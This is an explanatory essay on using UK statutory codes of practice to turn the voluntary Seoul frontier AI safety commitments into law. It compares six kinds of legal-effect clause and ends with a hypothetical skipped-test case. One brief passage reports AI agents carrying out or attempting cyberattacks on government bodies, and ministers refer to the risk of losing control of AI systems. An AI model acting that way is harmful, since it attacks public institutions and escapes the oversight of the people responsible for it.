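# Statutory codes of practice as a way of turning AI commitments into law

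## Voluntary AI commitments and what a statutory code of practice is

A statutory code of practice is a document, issued under a power in an Act of Parliament, that describes how to meet a legal duty. The Act sets the consequences of following the code or departing from it, and ministers or a regulator can revise the code without a new Act. The United Kingdom has dozens of these codes, of which the Highway Code is the best known. Others deal with police questioning, picketing and hazards at work. Since 2020, the Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's code, has covered how online services handle children's data.

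Britain has no such code for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence. These developers have made voluntary safety commitments, which the British government promised in 2024 to make binding. It has not done so. A statutory code is one of several instruments it could use.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute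 from the United Arab Emirates. None has its headquarters in Britain, although Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. More organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The main promise was to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for, what level of risk prompts it to act, and what it then does.

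Eight numbered paragraphs describe what the framework should contain and how the company should treat it. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It says how it will keep the risk below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also sets out what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

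In the remaining paragraphs, the company commits to giving named roles and enough resources to the work, improving its methods, and publishing how it is carrying out the commitments. It may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should still share them with "trusted actors", including its home government. It also agrees to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking its work. The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

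Read as a draft law, this text has one strong provision surrounded by loose ones. The promise not to build or release a model is about as strong as a corporate promise gets. But the company sets the threshold, judges whether its safeguards work, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. A company may change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons. The text ends with the statement that it "should be possible to assess" whether a threshold has been breached, but it doesn't specify who would assess this.

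The commitments are explicitly voluntary, and no one can enforce them. No Act stands behind them, no regulator is responsible for checking them, and a company that broke one would face bad publicity and perhaps a difficult meeting with officials. The British government is in an especially weak position because the text gives "home governments" a special part in setting thresholds and receiving confidential information, and defines a home government by where the company has its headquarters. Britain helped to secure the commitments but is not the home government of any of the original 16 companies.

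Supporters saw the limits of the Seoul commitments at the time. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government release that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of four developers had yet to give the pre-release access they had agreed to at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park. The magazine asked the responsible department when mandatory commitments would follow, and was told that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

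### The promise to legislate

Britain's Conservative government had by then partly conceded the case for binding rules. In its response of 6 February 2024 to a consultation on AI regulation, it gave its "initial thinking" on requirements for a few developers of the most powerful systems and, according to Computer Weekly, accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". It did not introduce a bill before it lost office that July.

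Labour promised to go further. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads, sets out the government's plans for new laws. In the speech of 17 July 2024, the new government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and BusinessCloud pointed out that no AI bill came with it. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, repeated the promise in October, according to the law firm BCLP's *Emerging Themes in Financial Regulation*. Tech Monitor reported that he then told a Financial Times summit that a bill would come the following year, formalise the voluntary agreements, and make the AI Safety Institute independent of his department. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is the government body that tests advanced models.

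Kyle gave his fullest account on 3 December 2024, in evidence to the House of Commons science committee. He said he did not think anyone could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. He also sought to reassure the companies, saying that he was not changing the code but "merely putting it on to a statutory footing", and that he did not want an AI law that tried to name every possible use of the technology. Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported the next day that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing.

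Kyle had spoken throughout of a "voluntary code", but a footnote to the UK Parliament transcript records his later clarification that he should have said "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". These commitments were a page or two of undertakings, not a code. They were written for companies to sign at a summit, and each company supplies the important content itself. A law that enforced them exactly as they stood would require a developer to have a policy and follow it, but let the developer decide how demanding the policy was. Requiring more would have made the commitments stricter, which Kyle had ruled out. He also did not say what form the law would take.

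The government did not introduce the bill. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) recorded that in January 2025 the government agreed with the same committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules. By the summer of 2025, ministers were instead discussing a wider bill in a later session of Parliament that would also cover copyright.

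That session opened on 13 May 2026, and none of the 37 bills and draft bills listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) is an AI bill. The speech is about three pages long and does not mention artificial intelligence, which appears only in the accompanying notes. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) cites the briefing on the Regulating for Growth Bill, where ministers proposed "sandboxes", controlled settings in which firms can try out new products. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* describes the omission as part of a pattern of spreading digital rules across many bills.

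Pressure grew again in the autumn, after reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in several countries. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, not a ban. Narayan's argument also has little bearing on models that companies train abroad and sell to British customers. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, meanwhile proposed a new global code, to follow Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

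In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that ministers were considering changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover the risk of losing control of AI systems and the reporting of near misses. He also said that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks. Yet his statement shows how much Britain does rely on their goodwill, since the AI Security Institute had kept its access to unreleased models by working for weeks with the laboratories and the American government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) carries his message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This request had no legal force and was close to what the companies had promised at Seoul two and a half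 years earlier.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Britain's early factory laws "achieved little" until 1833, when Parliament created inspectors to enforce them. He used this example to argue that expertise and institutions matter as much as statutes. The point is fair, though the 1833 inspectors also had a statute to enforce.

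Ministers then moved some way towards legal powers by tabling a new clause for the cyber bill in mid-October. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece hostile to the clause, Smith (2026) writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refused. By her account, the power would apply to a developer as a critical supplier when an energy company or a data centre depends on its model. This would be a power within cyber security law rather than a general statute on frontier AI, and on 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still listing gaps in the government's statutory powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

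The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law outright on 6 December 2026. He told an interviewer that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). His main worry was that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step, and he also opposed any legal duty of independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's worry has some support in research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared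 with the US. But the UK delays happened without any frontier AI statute, so they are little evidence of what a statute would add.

### The ladder of instruments

Kyle's phrase "statutory footing" could mean several things. British rules range from an Act of Parliament down to a promise that a trade body writes for its members, and a single hazard can be covered at every level. One example is legionella, a bacterium that grows in warm water systems and causes a serious form of pneumonia. Anyone who runs an office block or a hospital in Britain has to deal with all of the following.

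| Instrument | Who makes it | Example for legionella | If a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | It commits an offence |
| Regulations | A minister, under powers in an Act | Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 | It commits an offence |
| Statutory code | The Health and Safety Executive, with a minister's consent | Approved Code of Practice L8 | No offence in itself, but the departure counts against it in court |
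| Regulator's guidance | The Health and Safety Executive | Technical guidance HSG274 | No automatic consequence, though a court may treat the guidance as evidence of good practice |
| Technical standard | The British Standards Institution | BS 8580-1, on risk assessment | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
| Voluntary code | A trade association | The Legionella Control Association's code of conduct | At most, loss of membership |

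Documents with less legal force tend to be more detailed. The 1974 Act requires an employer to protect people's health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that covers legionella, scaffolding and almost every other risk at work. Under the code, the employer should assess the water system, appoint someone responsible and keep a written scheme of control. Only the guidance specifies that hot water should be stored at 60°C or more, a detail that Parliament has never voted on and that few people would want it to decide.

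A document's name is a poor guide to its legal force. The full title of BS 8580-1 includes the words "Code of practice", but it is a voluntary technical standard. If regulations later refer to a standard, or a regulator starts to treat a voluntary code as the mark of a competent firm, the document gains force that its authors could not have given it.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, which makes them the least binding option. Parliament could make them binding through prescriptive legislation, which would set detailed requirements for testing, thresholds and security in an Act or regulations. Or it could put a short duty in an Act, such as a duty to keep severe risks from frontier models within tolerable limits, and leave a statutory code to explain how a developer meets it. The choice matters a great deal because testing methods change from year to year, and a code, unlike an Act, can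 be changed without a bill.

### What makes a code statutory

A statutory code has four elements that distinguish it from the other documents on the ladder: a power in an Act to issue it, a legal duty that it gives guidance on (the parent duty), a prescribed procedure for making it, and a clause stating its legal effect. The Children's code has all four.

The power is in section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which required the Information Commissioner to prepare a code on the design of online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK data protection regulator, which a 2025 Act replaces with an Information Commission. The parent duties, the binding obligations that the code explains how to meet, are in general data protection law. They include the duties to process personal data fairly and to collect no more of it than necessary.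 To make the code, the Commissioner had to consult children, parents and experts in child development, among others. A minister then laid the draft before Parliament under the negative procedure, in which a draft takes effect unless either House votes against it within a set period, usually 40 days. The legal effect clause is section 127. A service does not break the law merely by departing from the code, but a court or the Commissioner must take the code into account where it is relevant to a question before them. Some other Acts give their codes more force, and others give less.

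A code issued without a statutory power is only its author's opinion, even if the author is an official body. It also needs a parent duty, because otherwise it has nothing to explain. The prescribed procedure lets people outside the regulator object before the code takes effect. Without a legal effect clause, each court would have to decide for itself how much weight to give the code.

The definition excludes some documents that look official, such as the British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The government published the code with an implementation guide at the end of January 2025, and the law firm King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round Up* lists both among that season's regulatory news. The code has 13 principles for developers and operators of AI systems, on matters such as securing the supply chain and testing before release. It is worded like a law, with "shall"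 marking a requirement and "should" a recommendation. But the code is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments. No Act gave ministers a power to issue it and no clause sets its legal effect, so a company that ignores every "shall" breaks no rule by doing so. The code is most likely to have influence as a technical standard, and the European standards body ETSI has since based one on it.

Some documents fail the test on only one element. *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, the government's guidance on child protection in England, has an Act behind it, a parent duty on local bodies to protect children's welfare, and a clause requiring those bodies to have regard to it. But the Act sets no procedure for making the guidance, so ministers can reissue it without putting a draft to Parliament. Lawyers call this kind of document statutory guidance, and courts can give it as much weight as many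 codes.

The Highway Code is harder to classify because it contains two kinds of rule. Some rules use "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and restate offences in Acts and regulations, which the code cites beside each rule. For example, a driver must wear a seat belt where the car has one, and must not use a hand-held phone while driving. These would still be offences if the rules were deleted from the code. Other rules use "should" or plain advice, such as leaving a gap of at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front on a fast road, or wearing a helmet on a bicycle. Breaking one of these is not in itself an offence, but under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a court case may rely on the breach as tending to prove or disprove liability.

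The "should" rules therefore make the Highway Code a statutory code in the full sense. Section 38 contains the power, the parliamentary procedure and the legal effect clause, but the Act has no single parent duty that the whole code explains. The relevant duties come from the offences of careless and dangerous driving and from the ordinary law of negligence. The advice to leave a two-second gap, for example, helps a court decide what a careful driver would have done. A code for frontier AI could well mix legal duties with advice in the same way. One line might restate a duty in its parent Act to publish a safety framework, and the next might advise on how many outside testers to invite. Its drafters would need to distinguish the two as clearly as the Highway Code does with capitals.

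### Quasi-legislation

Public lawyers call rules of this kind quasi-legislation. Robert Megarry, later a senior judge, used the term in a 1944 article in the *Law Quarterly Review* about official announcements and concessions, many of them on tax, that civil servants applied much as if they were law. Gabriele Ganz's book *Quasi-Legislation* (1987) extended the idea to codes of practice and government circulars, which had multiplied since then.

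One concern is weak parliamentary oversight. Under the negative procedure, neither House can amend a draft code, and the draft goes through by default if no one forces a vote. Some codes never reach Parliament; the legionella code needed only consultation and a minister's consent. In 2021 the House of Lords committee on delegated powers complained in *Democracy Denied?* about "disguised legislation", its term for instruments that work like law but often escape parliamentary oversight. Another concern is that a regulator may both write a code and enforce the parent duty, so a firm that interprets the duty differently has to argue with the regulator that wrote the code before the dispute reaches a judge.

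The other worry is that people, and sometimes officials, cannot tell advice from law. In January 2021, during the third national lockdown in England, Derbyshire police fined two women who had driven about five miles to walk by a reservoir. Government guidance was to stay local, but the regulations set no such limit, and the police withdrew the fines. A statutory code has an Act behind it, so it looks even more like law than that guidance did. A cautious firm may therefore treat every "should" as a "must", at a cost that Parliament never considered.

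The usual defence of letting a regulator write the code is that Parliament has neither the time nor the knowledge to settle details such as water temperatures, and that a bare statutory duty leaves everyone unsure what it requires until a court decides. This defence is probably stronger for frontier AI than for plumbing, because AI changes so quickly. The objection is stronger too, because much of the expertise is inside the companies that the code would bind, and members of Parliament would struggle to tell a demanding draft from a soft one. How serious the objection is depends heavily on the clause that sets the code's legal effect. The regulator has modest power if a court may merely consult the code, but comes close to making law if departing from it is enough to prove a breach unless the firm can show otherwise.

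## What legal force a code has

Between those two extremes, Parliament has written at least six kinds of legal effect clause. Under all of them, departing from a code is not in itself a breach of the law, so liability still depends on whether the firm breached the parent duty. The clauses differ in who must prove what, and in how much a departure helps the other side. Ranking them by strength is slightly artificial, because most of them disadvantage a firm that departs from a code, while a safe harbour mainly protects a firm that follows it.

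### Codes that courts and regulators must take into account

The Children's code has one of the weakest clauses. Section 127 of the Data Protection Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), requires courts and the Information Commissioner to take a provision of the code into account only if it was in force at the relevant time and appears relevant to the question. The code is also admissible in evidence.

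One of the code's standards is that location tracking should be off by default for children unless the service has a compelling reason to turn it on. If a puzzle game leaves it on, the Commissioner can penalise the company only for breaching a parent duty, such as the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary, and not for breaching the code itself. The Commissioner can use the code to show what "necessary" means in a game that children play. The company may answer that the game does need the data. Section 127 requires only that the Commissioner consider the code before accepting that answer. A decision that ignored the code altogether would be open to challenge.

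Under the wording on timing, a court judges a company's conduct by the version of the code in force at the time, even if the regulator has rewritten it before the hearing. This protects firms from being judged in hindsight, which would matter for frontier AI, where a test that was normal practice one year could look careless the next.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will soon give more codes this effect. Its *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* adds a new category of data protection codes and puts them through the same approval process as the Children's code, which brings them under section 127. While the Act was going through Parliament, ministers committed to using the new power for a code on AI and automated decisions. That code will deal with personal data, so it will do little to address whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

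The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which ministers have been trying to add powers over AI companies, contains a similar clause but is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would return to the bill on 7 December. As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) would let a minister issue a code for operators of essential services, some digital and managed service providers, and their critical suppliers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), from September, contains no changes to clause 38, which sets the code's legal effect.

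Clause 38 is slightly more favourable to firms than section 127, because failure to follow the code would be "not of itself evidence" that a firm had failed to meet the underlying requirement. Section 127 has no such words, so a departure from the Children's code can at least count as evidence. It is hard to say how much difference the extra words would make, because clause 38 also makes the code admissible and obliges courts and regulators to take it into account. On the most likely reading, a regulator could not prove a breach from the departure alone. It would need something else, such as expert evidence that the firm had left a known weakness open, and could then use the code to show what a competent firm would have done.

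MPs noticed the ambiguity when a committee examined the clause on 10 February 2026. TheyWorkForYou, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, has the debate under the title *Clause 36* (2026). Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, argued that the code's role in evidence would make it "binding in all but name". Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that firms could meet their duties in other ways but "may need to explain" why those ways were good enough.

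Spencer's description was too strong, since a firm with a sound alternative loses nothing under clause 38 by departing from the code. But Narayan's reply also went beyond the clause, which does not require a firm to explain itself. In practice, the difference between their accounts may be small, because a firm under investigation will usually explain itself anyway, and many firms will find it cheaper to follow the code than to prepare an explanation.

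Courts allow departures from the Mental Health Act code only for "cogent reasons". Spencer, a former consultant psychiatrist who had worked under that code, also asked whether the same would be true of the cyber code. Narayan offered to write to the committee about the case law, and the committee approved the clause without settling the question.

### The duty to have regard to a code

The "cogent reasons" test comes from *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2005. Munjaz was a patient at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital. Staff had put him in seclusion (locked alone in a room) four times, for up to 18 days. Under the Mental Health Act code, a doctor should have reviewed a secluded patient every four hours. Ashworth's own policy allowed longer gaps after the first day, and after the first week a patient could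 go more than a day without a doctor's review. Munjaz argued that the policy was unlawful because it departed from the code.

The Court of Appeal agreed with him, but the Lords found for the hospital by three to two. Lord Bingham, in the majority, held that the code was guidance, not instruction, but much more than advice a hospital was free to ignore. A hospital had to consider it with great care and could depart from it only for cogent reasons. The court would examine those reasons closely because so much was at stake for the patient.

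The majority accepted Ashworth's reasons for departing from the code. The code addressed psychiatric hospitals in general, where seclusion rarely lasts more than a few days, and did not deal with the small number of patients in high-security hospitals who remain dangerous for much longer. Lord Steyn, dissenting, thought the decision would allow hospitals to weaken the protection of vulnerable people. Lord Brown, also dissenting, thought human rights law required firmer rules on seclusion than a code each hospital could depart from. Munjaz took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against him in 2012.

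At the time of the events in *Munjaz*, the Mental Health Act did not expressly require hospitals to have regard to the code. Parliament added that duty in 2007, and the *Munjaz* test has governed it since. A have-regard duty differs in kind from section 127, under which someone else considers the code when deciding whether a firm broke the law. Anyone subject to a have-regard duty must consider the code before departing from it. The court examines the quality of that reasoning, so the judges in *Munjaz* did not have to decide whether four-hourly reviews were medically better.

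Have-regard duties nearly always fall on public bodies or on people who exercise public powers. Councils and state schools, for example, must have regard to the code on special educational needs. Private psychiatric hospitals must have regard to the Mental Health Act code, but only because they detain and treat patients under the Act. The reason is largely practical. People can challenge a public body's reasoning through judicial review, in which a court examines how the body reached its decision, but a company's private decisions are not normally open to that challenge. The other five kinds of clause all apply to private firms, and usually to public bodies in the same position, since a council also employs people and runs vehicles.

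The cyber bill could break this pattern. Under clause 35, regulations could require "a person", which in law can include a company, to have regard to a code. If ministers used that power, a data centre or a critical supplier would have to consider the code before choosing another method. A court might not demand cogent reasons for that choice, because Lord Bingham was dealing with people whom the state had locked up, and a company making technical choices would probably face a lighter test. Without such regulations, the answer to Spencer's question is probably no, because clause 38 does not require firms to have regard to a code.

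### Codes that either side can use as evidence of fault

Section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which gives the Highway Code its force, is more specific than either of these. It lets any party to a civil or criminal case rely on a breach of the code as "tending to establish or negative any liability" in dispute. This settles in advance that a breach can tend to show fault, whereas section 127 leaves the court to work out the significance of a departure.

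A breach of the Highway Code does not create a presumption of fault, however. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a car had hit a woman who was walking along a road at night with her back to the traffic, contrary to the code. The driver argued that she was partly to blame. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held, under an earlier version of the same clause, that a breach is one circumstance among others and does not oblige the person who committed it to offer an explanation.

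The Court of Appeal's 1975 decision in *Froom v Butcher* shows what such a clause can do. Froom was driving carefully when Butcher's car, on the wrong side of the road, collided head-on with his. Butcher was entirely to blame for the crash, but Froom was not wearing a seat belt, which would have prevented his head and chest injuries. The Highway Code advised drivers to wear seat belts, but the law did not require them to until 1983.

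English law reduces a claimant's damages if the claimant's own lack of care contributed to the harm. Lord Denning, giving the court's judgment, said that Butcher's driving had caused the accident but Froom's failure to wear a seat belt had contributed to his injuries. He cited the Highway Code's advice, along with evidence that belts saved lives, to show what a sensible driver would have done. The court cut Froom's damages by 20 per cent. For later cases, Lord Denning suggested a reduction of 25 per cent where a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, 15 per cent where it would have made them a good deal less severe, and none where it would have made no difference.

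Froom drove without a seat belt because he had seen crashes in which he thought a belt would have trapped the driver, and he believed he was safer without one. The court accepted that people held this view honestly but gave it no weight, because the test was what an ordinary careful person would do. Sincerity is therefore unlikely to help a firm that departs from a code because it prefers its own method. Under a clause like section 38(7), the firm has to expect an argument about whether a careful competitor would have shared that preference.

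In employment law, failing to follow a code can change how much compensation a worker receives. Acas, the public body that conciliates in workplace disputes, issues a code on disciplinary and grievance procedures, which employment tribunals must take into account where it is relevant. A tribunal can also raise a worker's award by up to 25 per cent if the employer unreasonably failed to follow the code, or cut it by up to 25 per cent if the worker did. The adjustment applies only if the worker wins the underlying claim. A similar rule for AI would suit disputes in which someone can prove a loss. It would do little about a developer whose breach of the code had not yet harmed anyone, unless Parliament applied the percentage to a regulator's fine.

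### Comply or explain

Telecoms law has a provision much like section 127. Under section 105H of the Communications Act 2003, a provider is not liable merely because it has departed from the telecoms security code, but courts and Ofcom, the communications regulator, must take the code into account. Section 105I creates a duty to explain failures to follow the code. Parliament added both sections in 2021.

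Section 105I applies when Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that a provider is departing, or has departed, from the code. Ofcom can then send a notice that names the provision, describes the suspected failure and directs the provider to confirm or deny it, with reasons. The provider must reply within a reasonable period set by Ofcom, and it breaks the law if it doesn't, even if its network is secure.

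The section doesn't deal with what happens if the provider's reasons are poor. Ofcom then has to decide whether the provider has breached the parent duty, which is to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the network. The explanation still helps Ofcom because it puts the provider's account on record early. A provider that has told the regulator in writing that it skipped a measure to save money will struggle to argue later that it had found a better one.

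Section 105I is narrower than the usual comply-or-explain rule. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, listed companies report their departures every year. A telecoms provider need not say anything until Ofcom asks, and Ofcom can ask only if it has grounds for suspicion. That is probably workable for phone networks, because customers notice outages and networks share equipment suppliers. Outsiders would have much less to notice if a developer skipped a test on a model used only by its own staff. If Parliament copied section 105I for frontier AI without adding a duty to report departures, the regulator might never learn enough to ask about them.

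### Safe harbour

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content. Under section 49, if a provider adopts all the applicable measures that a code recommends for a particular duty, the law treats it as complying with that duty. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* calls this a "safe harbour".

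The safe harbour applies to each duty separately. A video site that adopts every measure on illegal content but ignores those on complaints is protected only for its illegal content duties. A site needs to adopt only the measures relevant to its service, so one without live streaming can ignore the measures on live streaming.

A provider may use alternative measures instead, but it must then pay particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. When Ofcom assesses those measures, it must consider whether they apply to all the areas of the service that the duty covers, and whether they contain safeguards for privacy and expression. Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025) points out that the provider must also keep a record of what it has done. Otherwise its position is close to that of a company that has departed from the Children's code. Under section 50, also in Part 3, the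 departure does not in itself make the provider liable, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account.

A safe harbour gives firms certainty but limits what the regulator can enforce. If a forum adopts every recommended measure and children still find material that encourages self-harm, Ofcom cannot find the forum in breach of the duty, however obvious an extra precaution might have been. It can only improve the code for the future. Any gap in the code is therefore a gap in the law until somebody fills it, and a firm has no legal reason to do more than the code recommends.

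A code that offers a safe harbour also has to be specific. If it recommended only "appropriate testing", a firm could claim protection for almost anything. Ofcom notes that its measures must by law be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve. That standard is easier to meet for a complaints button than for a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. A more detailed code is also likely to go out of date sooner.

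Parliament has since added nearly the same wording to the *Communications Act 2003* for "radio selection services", such as voice assistants that find a station when a listener asks for it.

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a softer version for the cyber bill, with a presumption in favour of firms that meet recognised security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001. According to UK Parliament's September list of amendments, a regulator could rebut the presumption if it had reasonable grounds to believe that a firm had met the standard and still failed in its duty. This would give firms less certainty than section 49, but it would also prevent them from relying on a standard they knew was out of date. That looks like the better trade-off for a technology that changes as quickly as frontier AI.

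### The reversed burden of proof

Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the strictest of the six clauses and the oldest of those now in force. Failing to observe an approved code does not in itself make anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings. But in a criminal prosecution for breach of a health and safety duty, a departure from the code can be enough to prove the breach unless the defendant shows that it met the duty in another way.

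A hospital might be prosecuted after its hot water system infects patients with legionella. The prosecutor proves that the hospital lacked the written scheme of control that the approved code calls for. If the court considers that part of the code relevant to something the prosecutor must prove, such as a failure to control the risk, it must treat that failure as proved. The hospital can avoid that finding only by satisfying the court that it controlled the risk by other means, for instance by replacing the old tanks with heaters that store no warm water and having its engineers check them every week.

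A prosecutor normally has to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Here the prosecutor has to prove the departure from the code to that standard, often just by showing that a document doesn't exist. The defendant then has to show that its alternative was good enough, but only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), so it loses if the court is undecided.

The Court of Appeal accepted a similar rule, in section 40 of the same Act, in *R v Davies* (2002), even though criminal defendants are normally presumed innocent until the prosecutor proves otherwise. Section 40 requires an employer to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The court reasoned that the employer had chosen to run a business that put people at risk, and knew better than any prosecutor what precautions it had taken. It also gave weight to the fact that the offence did not carry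 a prison sentence, though it now does. The point about knowledge applies more strongly to AI developers, because they hold the models and the test results and employ many of the people qualified to interpret them.

Section 17 contains no safe harbour. The Health and Safety Executive partly makes up for this by stating, in a standard notice at the front of its approved codes, that following the advice is enough to comply with the law on the points it covers. An employer would have good reason to rely on the regulator's notice, but it does not bind a court as section 49 does.

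The arguments open to a defendant also depend on the parent duty. According to HSE's guidance on proof, "shall" in a statute can impose an absolute obligation. A defendant under an absolute obligation cannot argue that compliance was impracticable or even impossible. If the duty is to do what is "reasonably practicable", a defendant can argue about cost and effort as well as results.

### One skipped test under six clauses

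A hypothetical case shows how these clauses differ. Suppose an Act of Parliament requires developers of frontier AI to take reasonable steps to keep severe risks from their models within tolerable limits. A code under the Act recommends that a developer "test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally". A company trains a model and gives it to 300 of its engineers without running the test.

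When the regulator finds out, the company says it had a better method. It had tested a smaller model trained on the same data and used the results to predict what the larger one could do. It had also confined the new model to a closed network, where a second model monitored its actions. Nobody has been harmed. Expert witnesses disagree about whether these measures were as good as the test in the code. The court hears them all, gives the code whatever weight the Act requires, and still cannot decide.

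If the Act follows section 127, the company wins if the court cannot decide whether its steps were reasonable, because the regulator has to prove that they were not. The company doesn't have to prove that its method was better. Clause 38's wording on evidence would strengthen the company's position slightly further.

If Parliament extended a have-regard duty to companies, the court would instead ask whether the company considered the code before it skipped the test, and whether it had cogent reasons for skipping it. A duty on the regulator alone would leave the company's position under section 127 unchanged. A memo written beforehand, explaining why prediction suited this particular model, would probably protect the company even though the experts disagree, much as Ashworth hospital's reasons protected it. If the company's lawyers thought of the argument only after the regulator's letter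 arrived, the company would have breached the duty, even if its method was excellent.

Under a clause like section 38(7), the regulator can rely on the skipped test as evidence that the company was at fault. The burden of proof remains with the regulator, as *Powell v Phillips* shows, so an undecided court must still find for the company, but the evidence makes the court less likely to be undecided. The company's sincere confidence in its method will not help it unless other careful developers would have felt the same, just as Froom's dislike of seat belts did not help him.

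Under a comply-or-explain rule copied from the telecoms Act, the regulator must suspect that a company has departed from the code before it can demand reasons. If the company gives its reasons when asked, it has met its duty to explain, and the regulator still has to prove a breach of the parent duty. If the company ignores the demand, it has breached the duty to explain, even if its method was sound.

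By skipping the test, the company has given up any safe harbour. If it had run the test, it would have won without having to argue its case, even if the test was useless for this kind of model. Its position is now much the same as under section 127, and it wins if the court cannot decide. If it kept no record of what it did instead, it may have broken a separate duty to keep one.

The company clearly loses only if the burden of proof is reversed. The prosecutor uses the company's own logs to prove that the engineers had the model before anyone had tested it. The company must then satisfy the court that its method met the parent duty, and the court convicts because it is not satisfied.

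| Legal effect clause | What the regulator must prove | What the developer must show | Who wins if the court cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take into account | That the developer's steps were unreasonable; the code is relevant material | Nothing, though it will want to defend its method | Developer |
| Have-regard duty, extended to firms | That the developer ignored the code or lacked cogent reasons | That it considered the code beforehand and had good reasons | Developer if it has a record of its reasons, otherwise regulator |
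| Evidence of fault | That the steps were unreasonable; the skipped test tends to show it | Nothing, but its sincere belief will not help | Developer, though the court is less likely to be undecided |
| Comply or explain | Grounds to suspect a departure, then a breach of the parent duty | Its reasons, when the regulator asks | Developer, if it answered |
| Safe harbour | That the alternative did not meet the parent duty | A record of the alternative | Developer; if it had run the test, there would be no case |
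| Reversed burden | Only that the developer skipped a relevant test | That its method met the parent duty | Regulator |

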